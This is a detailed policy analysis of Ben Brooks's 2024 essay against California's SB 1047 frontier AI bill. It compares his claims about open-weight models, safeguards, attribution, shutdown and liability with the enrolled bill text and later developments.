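# Ben Brooks's critique of California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

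## The bill, the author and his main claim

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Ben Brooks criticized the bill in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024), an essay published in Tech Policy Press on 23 August, days before the last votes. Brooks was then Head of Public Policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

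Brooks grants that no clause of the bill prohibits releasing a model openly. He objects that several clauses impose duties a developer can carry out only while it keeps control of the model, so companies would have to stop releasing models openly to comply with the law. Wiener maintained that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open-source". Brooks thinks the lack of an express ban makes matters worse, because an indirect restriction attracts less scrutiny.

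### Releasing a model's weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. These companies can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can remove the original developer's safeguards. Brooks mostly calls such models "open" and sometimes "open-source", a common term in the 2024 debate, though strictly "open-source" covers more than the weights.

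For Brooks, the main value of open models is the freedom to experiment with them. Outside researchers can probe a model for faults, and businesses can build software assistants or financial tools on it without handing private data to a third party.

An open release is permanent because a developer can take down its download page but can't control copies on other people's machines. Brooks cites Meta's open Llama 3 model, which had more than eight million downloads in a single month, and asks how any company could rescind files that so many people hold. Supporters of the bill accepted that releases are permanent but drew the opposite conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who backed the bill, wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that open models can be unsafe precisely because nobody can shut down every copy. The two sides agree about the technology but disagree about what the bill would have required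 of a developer that no longer controls every copy of its model.

### What the bill required

*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text the California Legislature sent to the governor, covered only models above a high threshold of training compute and cost. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the copies under its control, and publish a written safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for mass-casualty events, certain kinds of damage above $500 million and comparably grave harms. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would send an annual signed statement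 to the state Attorney General, who could sue for penalties, damages or a court order.

SB 1047 let developers release a model without official approval, so it was not a licensing regime. They had up to 30 days after release to submit their first compliance statement. The bill also reserved a seat for someone from the open-source community on the nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the regulations and guidance under the act. These features matter for judging Brooks's alarm, but neither answers his complaint about the duties themselves.

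### The shape of the argument

Brooks goes through the bill's duties in turn and argues that an open developer cannot prevent strangers from misusing or modifying its model, or trace what their systems do back to it. He would worry less if the bill covered only weapons of mass destruction, but he thinks its definition of harm includes kinds of losses that nearly any digital technology can contribute to. He expects the thresholds to catch more models, including benign ones, as training budgets grow. He predicts that researchers and start-ups will lose the models they build on, and that the United States will come to depend on a handful of firms that charge for access.

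He also anticipates the objection that the bill requires only what is "reasonable" and "appropriate". He says those words are too vague to rely on because a jury would decide their meaning only at trial, and that few developers would take that risk.

This reply changes the argument more than Brooks acknowledges. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of "binding guarantees" and says the bill "requires the impossible". But if a court applies a standard of reasonableness, it should not fault a developer merely for failing to do the impossible, which leaves Brooks with a claim about uncertainty. Zvi reads the text this way too, as not requiring developers to take unreasonable precautions.

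Yet Zvi also says that a developer who cannot, with reasonable care, put appropriate safeguards on a dangerous model should halt until the problem is fixed. For an open-weight model, halting means not releasing it. Brooks could fairly answer that he was warning about this outcome, at least for models dangerous enough to need safeguards that do not survive release. It is harder to say how many models that would include, and Brooks gives no estimate in his essay.

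### From introduction to passage

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. The bill changed considerably between its first and last versions. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects these versions, includes an early one that required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". That meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. Without that determination, the developer had heavier duties, including providing a shutdown capability.

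The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In June, staff of a California Assembly committee set out amendments to it. These would remove a related exemption, add third-party audits from 2028 and let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model.

The largest late revision came in mid-August, after objections from industry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and Zvi traces many of the changes to its proposals. Legislators dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave most of its reporting role to the Attorney General. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and brought the first audits forward to 2026. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would also no longer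 certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the text no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies a court could order.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. Accounts of the tally differ, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a bill-tracking page, records 48 votes in favour. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes, and approved them on 29 August by 30 to 9.

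Brooks complained that California would have spent "less than six months" on the bill, compared with three years for the European Union's AI Act. The legislature took more than six and a half months from the bill's introduction, which is still much less time than the EU took.

### Which version Brooks was reading

Brooks published his essay on 23 August, amid a series of amendments, so he may have criticized clauses that had already been removed. He counts nine rounds of amendments, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten, with the ninth dated 19 August and the tenth 22 August.

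Brooks was therefore probably working from the 19 August text. That also fits his reference to ten million dollars of modification by bad actors, since the mid-August changes that Zvi lists included a fixed ten-million-dollar threshold for fine-tuning. But he also mentions "assurances", which recalls the standard that those changes had removed. Perhaps he drafted part of the essay earlier and updated it.

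The tenth round of amendments made little difference to his case. The summaries that precede the 19 and 22 August versions describe the same main duties. Zvi quotes the bill as it stood after the mid-August amendments, and his quotations of the cybersecurity duty and the definition of full shutdown match the 22 August wording. He paraphrases the provisions on other safeguards and attribution, and his paraphrase agrees in substance with the later text, including the qualifier "reasonable care".

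The bill also did not change in any important way between 22 August and its passage. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that the clauses on safeguards, attribution and shutdown are identical in the two texts. The only edits to the opening summary are some commas and the replacement of "operable" with "operative".

It is reasonable, then, to compare Brooks's descriptions with the enrolled bill. Where they differ, a late amendment is unlikely to be the reason. He does err once by attributing the "full shutdown" requirement to "earlier drafts". The bill still contained it in August, though it covered only models and copies that the developer controls.

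### Brooks and his employers

Before moving to AI, Brooks worked on regulation for Uber, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Wing, Google's drone-delivery service, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Source Lawfare* (2025), the announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard. These companies' products developed faster than the rules governing them. He holds degrees in law, history and English from the University of Sydney. For Stability AI, he testified in the US Senate and the UK Parliament and dealt with EU officials over the AI Act, so he has first-hand knowledge of the EU negotiations when he compares California with Brussels.

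After leaving Stability AI, Brooks became a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's research centre on the internet and society, where he studied how AI legislation directly and indirectly affects open models. In March 2025 he gave a talk there on the policy consequences of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose capable, freely downloadable models had shocked Washington. OpenUK's speaker profile, *Ben Brooks*, lists his later post as Head of Public Policy at Black Forest Labs, which develops image models, and a continuing affiliation with Harvard.

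Both AI companies had a commercial stake in the question. Stability AI became known for letting the public download Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs has also released weights for some of its models. Free distribution brings such firms users and attracts outside developers who improve their models and build products on them. A law that made release legally risky would have threatened that business model. The essay is best read as advocacy by an expert with an interest in the outcome, and its forecasts deserve more caution than its account of how open release works.

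### Was California an outlier?

Brooks's most sweeping claim is that SB 1047 would make California "the world's most extreme regulatory outlier". In support, he writes that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed disclosure requirements but did not regulate what models can do or how developers distribute them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had recently declined to endorse limits on the availability of powerful models. Most of the hundred-odd AI bills in Congress dealt with the use of AI systems rather than model development.

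The federal half of the comparison is sound. The executive order mainly required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs, security measures and safety tests. In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time but left the option open, urging the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

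Brooks understates what European law requires. The AI Act demands more than disclosure from developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and secure the models against theft, even if they release them openly. The Act also presumes that a model belongs in this class at a tenth of the training compute that SB 1047 specified, so its compute threshold covers more models.

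California's bill went further on release itself. It expressly barred making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, extended the developer's duties to many modified copies, and let the Attorney General sue over violations. Neither the executive order nor the NTIA report contained anything like that, and Brooks was right to single the bill out. "Outlier" is a fair description of it among American rules in 2024. Calling it "the world's most extreme" would require a survey of laws worldwide, but he compares California with only one foreign jurisdiction, whose law was stricter than he allows.

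## Safeguards, attribution and shutdown after a model is released

Brooks thinks an open developer cannot perform three of the bill's duties: protecting a model against misuse and modification, tracing the model's actions back to it, and shutting it down. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can do all three. Once other people hold copies, whether the developer can comply depends largely on which copies each clause covered. The bill limited some duties to copies "controlled by the developer" but left that limit out of others.

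### Safeguards

Brooks worries most about a requirement for "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against misuse and modification. He argues that open developers have limited control over what others do with their models.

Brooks's quotation stops one word too early. Section 22603(a)(1) of the bill that the California Legislature passed required developers to put "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" in place before training began, to guard "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's laptop was a derivative outside the developer's control, and the clause did not cover it. The clause is mainly about intruders stealing or tampering with weights. An April draft of the bill made that clearer by listing theft and the accidental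 escape of weights from the developer's custody.

Section 22603(b)(3) would have supported Brooks's argument better. It required a developer, before release, to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" so that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It omitted the phrase "controlled by the developer", which the drafters used elsewhere in the same section, so a court would probably have treated the omission as deliberate. The developer had to consider copies outside its control, including those whose safeguards someone had removed.

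Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a think-tank commentary that defends the bill against several of its critics, reports that the safeguards on a leading open model can be removed in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, also raised the problem. It pointed out that the original developer would be responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute threshold for a model to be covered by the bill.

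The staff cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which they put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth as much data. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning between that amount and the threshold. The committee responded by letting a state body adjust the threshold later.

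The bill's defenders reply that it requires reasonable care, not a guarantee. Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that developers would have to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risk, and that eliminating the risk would be impossible. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. This is a good answer to developers who fear blame for every conceivable misuse.

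The final bill's reasonable care standard is less help to a developer whose model becomes dangerous once its refusals are removed. Understanding AI's July 2024 newsletter article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* observed that Meta probably cannot stop a downloader from removing a model's restrictions through fine-tuning, so the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. The article addressed an earlier draft with a stricter standard, but the problem remains in the final text. Brookings also accepts that a jury might find that a developer failed to take reasonable care by releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, though it notes that existing negligence law might lead to the same verdict.

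Brooks is therefore right about one class of models, because of a clause he did not quote. The safeguards duty would have added little beyond testing for a model that stays harmless even without its refusals. Wiener thought every model available in 2024 was in that group, and that the next generation probably would be too.

### Attribution

Brooks's second objection is about privacy. The bill called for a model's actions to be "accurately and reliably attributed", and Brooks says this requires a level of surveillance "inconsistent with open release". He argues that developers cannot be expected to track what people do with a downloaded model, and compares this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write or print.

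Two weeks earlier, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open AI development, had made a similar argument in a letter to Wiener. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that a developer could not control its users' actions without seriously harming their privacy.

Section 22603(b)(4) was milder than Brooks's quotation suggests. The clause required a developer to "take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible," that others could attribute the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harms, "to them". Brooks leaves out both qualifiers. "Them" refers to the models, and the clause does not mention users.

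The April draft of SB 1047 extended attribution to "any user responsible for those actions", which for downloaded weights might well have required the monitoring Brooks describes. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed striking those words, and the enrolled bill does not contain them. Brooks describes the duty as tracing actions back to the "underlying model", which matches the later text, but his comparison to a paper company fits the earlier one. A paper maker can put a watermark in its sheets that identifies the mill without revealing who bought them or what they wrote, and the final clause required something close to that.

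### Can a developer mark weights it gives away?

Text watermarks and model fingerprints might have satisfied the duty. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing that a detector can pick up. A fingerprint is a hidden trait of the model itself, such as a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, that lets a developer recognise its model inside someone else's product. Checking a fingerprint usually requires access to the suspect system, so it would be little help to an investigator who has only a suspicious document. A watermark could help that investigator if it lasted.

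Companies that host their own models can add a watermark as the model picks each word. The software slightly favours a secret, shifting set of words, and a detector later measures how often those words turn up. Anyone running downloaded weights can switch this software off, so a developer that releases its weights has to build the preference into them.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) marks a model's text by changing only the model's final layer, which converts its internal state into scores for each possible next word. The detector compares how probable a passage is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model. In tests on two models of about seven billion parameters, it caught at least 99% of marked text while wrongly flagging 1% of other text. It works without the user's identity or the prompt, so this kind of attribution involves no surveillance.

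The method requires the developer to keep the original final layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. That rules out models whose original weights are already public. The detector's score is also not a formal statistical test with a known error rate for every source of text, which could matter if a court had to decide whether an attribution was "reliable".

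The larger problem is that people modify open models all the time. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that watermarks survive quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, but are not durable against other common changes. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and could detect it in about 98% of outputs. After they fine-tuned the model on subjects such as mathematics or German, an ordinary customisation not meant to remove the watermark, detection fell to roughly 15–25% on the fine-tuned subject and 28–40% on others.

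Merging, which combines the weights of several models into one, further weakens the watermark. Scharff and colleagues reduced this effect by repeatedly blending the model with its unmarked original during training and adjusting it until the blend still carried the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over standard watermark training. Bakshi and colleagues report that their watermark is harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier ones, but fine-tuning still weakens it.

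Someone determined could probably have removed a lab's watermark, and the tools of 2024 were weaker than these. Removal would not by itself have put the lab in breach, because the duty went only as far as was reasonably possible and the bill told developers to consider industry best practices. A lab that embedded the best available watermark would have had a strong defence even if someone later removed it. Brooks's remaining complaint is about uncertainty, since no developer could be sure whether a court would expect a watermark that might slightly degrade the model's writing and then fade. The research also concerns text, and an AI system that carries out a cyberattack may leave too little writing for any watermark to help.

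### Full shutdown

The enrolled bill still required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, in section 22603(a)(2), though Brooks wrongly described this as a requirement only of earlier drafts. The drafts differed in which copies of a model a developer had to be able to shut down.

The April definition of shutdown covered every copy and derivative on any computer or storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. On a broad reading, this included anyone's laptop, and Brooks's point about the millions of Llama 3 downloads would have been a strong objection. Wiener assured developers in May that the duty applied only while a model was in their possession and ended once they open-sourced it.

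On 5 June the California Legislature amended the definition along those lines. It now covered machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, a very large group of linked machines capable of training AI. It also exempted models released under licences that the parties do not negotiate individually, as is normal for open models. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the exemption was hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

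The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a simpler definition. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself, and the definition would no longer cover derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee wrote in its analysis that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

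That reassurance was slightly premature. The June definition limited derivatives to those "controlled by a developer" but also listed "a covered model" with no such limit. Brookings points out that this could seem to include a model whose weights were already public, and so hesitates to call the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's warning about a kill switch a misrepresentation. The final amendments resolved the ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer" to that item as well.

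The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that once a developer has released a model's weights, copies that other people use are outside its control and the shutdown requirement does not apply to them. The enrolled text supports this reading. Brooks's third objection was a fair criticism of the spring drafts, but it does not apply to the bill that passed.

Someone worried about open models could make the opposite complaint, that the shutdown duty did nothing about the copies that were hardest to stop. The bill's one partial backstop applied to operators of computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to cut off the resources that customer was using to train or run models. This would not have affected someone running a downloaded copy on their own hardware.

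### One release from start to finish

Suppose a lab plans to train a model large enough for the bill to cover, then release the weights. Before training starts, it must secure its systems and be able to halt the training run and every copy of the model it operates. It must also write a protocol explaining how its tests will assess later modifications, which the bill defines to include "removing safeguards". Testing only the version that refuses dangerous requests would therefore be hard to defend, and the obvious course is for the lab to remove the refusals itself and test what the model can do without them.

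If the model, stripped of its safeguards, would not materially help someone cause a critical harm, the lab can record its tests, build in a watermark and release the weights. If it would, the lab needs a safeguard that others cannot easily undo, perhaps keeping hazardous material out of the training data. Section 22603(c) forbids the release if an unreasonable risk remains.

If someone downloads the weights and spends far less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune away the model's refusals, that person does not count as a developer and has no duties under the bill. The lab does not have to shut down the modified copy, monitor it or find out who has it. While the original model remains available, the lab must continue its annual reviews, audits and compliance statements. It must also report safety incidents affecting the model, or derivatives the lab controls, within 72 hours of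 learning of them.

Because of a drafting error, the enrolled bill, read literally, counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The stranger's cheap version would therefore not be a derivative, even though a copy whose refusals someone had removed by editing the weights directly, without new data, would be. The sponsors cannot have meant this, since they describe a derivative in their summary as any copy or modified version.

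The lab would have been unwise to rely on the slip, because section 22603(b)(3) also required safeguards against the original model "materially enabling" a critical harm. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a developer would escape responsibility if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. An attacker who needed only an afternoon and a few dollars because the lab had already done the expensive training could not have built one from scratch as easily.

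## Liability for misuse, and which models would be covered

Brooks's most specific charge against the bill stems from how easily people can strip an open model's safeguards. He writes that a developer would have to "guarantee" that its model, "even with ten million dollars of modification by sophisticated bad actors", could not cause $500 million in economic losses. He calls this an impossibly high standard because nearly any digital technology can contribute to losses of that size, such as software libraries that end up in malware and messaging apps that fraudsters use.

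His sentence combines three parts of the bill and adds the word "guarantee," which is his own. The $500 million comes from the definition of critical harm, and the $10 million from the rules on when someone who fine-tunes a model takes over responsibility for it. The "sophisticated" attackers seem to come from the cybersecurity clause, which covered only copies under the developer's control.

### What counted as a critical harm

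The California Legislature defined a critical harm as one of the following, if a covered model or its derivative caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
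- deaths or losses on the same scale caused by a model working largely unsupervised, if its conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence had a person done it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A $500 million loss is therefore not enough by itself. If scammers used a chatbot to write their messages, the fraud would fall outside the definition unless the model ran the scheme largely unsupervised or a court read the last item broadly enough to include it. Malware would count only if it hit systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy or public health. Brooks is more convincing when he says the bill covers "cumulative" harms. The cyberattack item includes a "series" of attacks, and the item on unsupervised models does not require the damage to come from a single incident.

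The bill also did not hold developers responsible for harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. One commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post by a supporter of the bill, worried that this exclusion would cover almost nothing because the law's "ordinary person" knows very little. Another replied that the test was access rather than knowledge, and that smaller models outside the bill already gave laypeople access to most published information. The bill's wording favours the second reading. However, the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers into a bioweapon as an example of something the exclusion would not protect.

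The definition also excluded harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. *My takes on SB 1047* guesses that a model that halved the cost of a bioweapon probably would not count as materially enabling the harm, while one that cut the cost a hundredfold probably would. This requirement weakens Brooks's comparison with software libraries, since an attacker can usually replace one library with another.

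### A guarantee and reasonable care

Strict liability would work like a guarantee, since a company would pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, wanted that rule for frontier developers and thought the bill fell short of protecting the public. Brookings lists "guarantee" among the words opponents used to misrepresent the bill. It points out that even the older standard of "reasonable assurance" came with a statement that it did not mean full or practical certainty.

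*My takes on SB 1047* illustrates the difference. A developer tests an open model thoroughly, finds that it cannot help make a bioweapon, and releases it. Years later, someone makes the model dangerous by inventing a new way to build software around it. The developer would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have foreseen the invention.

Reasonable care also takes benefits into account. For example, motorists aren't expected to drive at two miles an hour, even though that would prevent most deaths. In July 2024, Understanding AI was unsure whether Meta could defend a release by arguing that its model helped more people secure computer systems than attack them. The August change to reasonable care made that defence easier to raise, and Zvi explicitly says the standard balances costs against benefits.

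Brooks was wrong about the legal standard, but a narrower version of his concern about the $10 million is valid. *My takes on SB 1047* concedes that once models can contribute to critical harms, it will be very hard to build safeguards into an open model that withstand $10 million of tampering. It favors keeping such a model private unless the benefits of release outweigh the danger.

### Who would decide what was reasonable

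Brooks answers that "reasonable" is vague, and that a jury would settle its meaning only at trial. Zvi doesn't dispute this, writing that reasonable care ultimately "means whatever judges and juries decide it means".

Section 22606(b) gave courts four factors to consider, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
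- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

A developer can check most of these before release, especially whether it has followed its own protocol. An open developer is at a disadvantage when compared with others, because most of its peers at the frontier keep their weights private and can rely on monitoring users and closing accounts. Brooks made a similar complaint a year later in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, arguing that closed-source practices were setting the customs by which courts would judge everyone. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue more specific guidance, but only by January 2027, a year after the bill's penalties could begin.

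Much of the uncertainty already existed in negligence law. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that courts have decided few if any cases about general-purpose models. They write that a developer's liability for a stranger's misuse would depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable, and they call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable". States could reach different answers, as they have for gun manufacturers. Most viable claims also settle before judgment, so precedents accumulate slowly.

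That supports Brooks's view that developers would wait a long time for clear rules. But he writes as if only SB 1047 would create this problem, when developers would face the same standard in any negligence suit. The bill would have added a public enforcer and a written protocol that a plaintiff could compare with the developer's conduct.

### What a violation could cost

If the Attorney General sued over a breach of the safety duties, a court could fine the developer. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. These fines applied only if the violation harmed people or property, involved theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach $500 million, though the duties concerned critical harms.

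Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, and issue injunctions. Brookings writes that the Attorney General could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but the bill places a similar limit on the fines and lists injunctions separately. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that California courts grant an injunction only against a threat of irreparable injury, so getting one early would still have been hard.

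Brooks doesn't mention section 22606(c), which would have helped his case. It voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability under the act or shifted it to users in exchange for access. Open-model licences commonly disclaim liability for what users do, and those disclaimers would have been no defence against the Attorney General.

### A $150 million model

Suppose a lab trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations at a market cost of $150 million and publishes the weights. An attacker spends $5,000 fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, gets precise instructions for disabling a power grid, and uses them to cause $600 million of damage.

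The attacker has committed crimes but is not a "developer" under SB 1047. The Attorney General could sue the lab, but would have to prove that the lab breached a duty and that its model materially enabled the attack. The lab might have breached a duty by testing only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. The fine could reach $15 million, or $45 million for a later violation, and damages could be far larger because the loss was so great. If the lab had tested the model without its refusals, found no dangerous ability and followed a protocol as good as its competitors', it would have a strong defence despite the damage.

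Suppose another company fine-tunes the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $40 million. This exceeds both $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations, so the result is a new covered model and the company becomes its developer. The original lab is no longer responsible for that version as a derivative, but it should already have considered in its own protocol whether others could use its model to create another dangerous one.

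Responsibility would have passed from the original lab to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner crossed both the 3 × 10^25-operation and $10 million thresholds, so Brooks's figure of $10 million was too low for 2024. Understanding AI estimated that July that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, which puts 3 × 10^25 at about $30 million. If a company had spent $20 million, the original lab would still have been responsible for the result. Zvi expected the price of 3 × 10^25 operations to drop below $10 million by January 2027, after which responsibility would depend on the $10 million threshold.

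The enrolled bill's definition of a derivative mistakenly puts the word "exceeds" before $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the attacker's $5,000 job. The law firm Foley's (2024) summary of the July text describes a derivative simply as a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The August drafters apparently added the cost wording from the definition of a covered model without reversing it. Lawyers' summaries of the final bill define derivatives differently. Pillsbury (2024) lists any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, says fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, but that is the test for a new covered model. Neither firm mentions the mismatch. A court might have corrected the error, because section 7 of the bill called for a liberal reading that served the act's purposes.

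### Which models were large enough

Apart from these large fine-tunes, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. Because a model had to exceed both thresholds, regulators could exempt models by raising the compute threshold but could not cover one that cost less than $100 million to train.

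Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) reported that no existing model reached the bill's threshold, but that the next generation of leading models would probably exceed it. Brooks argued that training budgets were growing several times over each year, and that the bill would soon cover "benign" models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model when it came out in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A successor would have needed 2.6 times as much computing power to reach 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers the whole industry, but it is a usable estimate of the growth in computing power a large lab could devote to each new model. At that rate, Llama's successors would have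 passed 10^26 operations around August 2025.

The cost test would have taken longer to meet. At 2024 prices, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $38 million. Zvi's forecast implies computing prices would fall by about 37% a year. The cost of training each new model would then rise by 57% a year and pass $100 million around September 2026, for a model trained with about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. If prices fell by 60% a year, the training cost would not rise and the bill would never cover these models. Brooks's "soon" was a fair guess, but it depended on training compute growing faster than computing prices fell.

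Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supports his broader point about growth. It projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, though it did not apply the $100 million test.

Brooks is less convincing about covered models that are benign. He says such a model "cannot be released openly while satisfying this bill", since an open developer cannot control modifications, track use or give the assurances he thinks the bill demands. Those reasons are much weaker for a model that stays harmless however people modify it. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says that developers could open-source a covered model if they tested its safety. A harmless model would still have needed a protocol, tests and an annual audit. Zvi cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available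 for under $500,000, or half a percent of the lowest training cost the bill covered. Developers would find it harder to establish that a model is benign, because they can't be certain until many other people have tried to modify it.

### The "regulatory cliff"

In his 2025 essay, Brooks argues that exempting cheaper or smaller models creates a "regulatory cliff", because the developer of an open model that crosses the threshold could face indeterminate liability "with no clear path to compliance". Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $99 million on training a model would have had no duties, but all of them would have applied at $101 million if the model also passed the compute threshold.

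A cautious company might therefore publish its smaller models and keep the largest private. In 2024, Understanding AI described a possible market in which open models were much weaker than proprietary ones. Crossing the bill's threshold would have increased legal risk most for models capable of serious harm. A harmless model just over the threshold would have brought its developer paperwork and some legal uncertainty, but little risk of a large judgment.

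Brooks says governments could instead, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before releasing a model, share the findings with public institutes and document why they decided to release it. SB 1047 already required testing, records and audits, so much of his remaining objection is to letting a court punish a developer for a release decision that turns out badly.

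### Open releases since the veto

It is uncertain whether any open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations by late 2026, partly because some developers do not disclose how they trained their models. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its active parameters per token by its number of training tokens, then by six. With the figures in Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, this gives about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the threshold, for DBRX, which Databricks released in 2024. The tracker's figures do not allow the same estimate for Grok-1, because xAI did not disclose the number of training tokens.

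Many of the strongest open models probably fell below the bill's threshold for coverage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor" and notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, though the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. SB 1047 would not have covered any of these models if its training fell below either threshold, however capable it was. That makes Brooks's prediction of a general halt to open release look too strong, but it also suggests that the bill could have missed models its supporters would want tested.

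American companies moved in different directions. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years. Brooks observes that OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that Google released Gemma 4 under a permissive licence, while Meta released its first proprietary model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta had already delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable systems.

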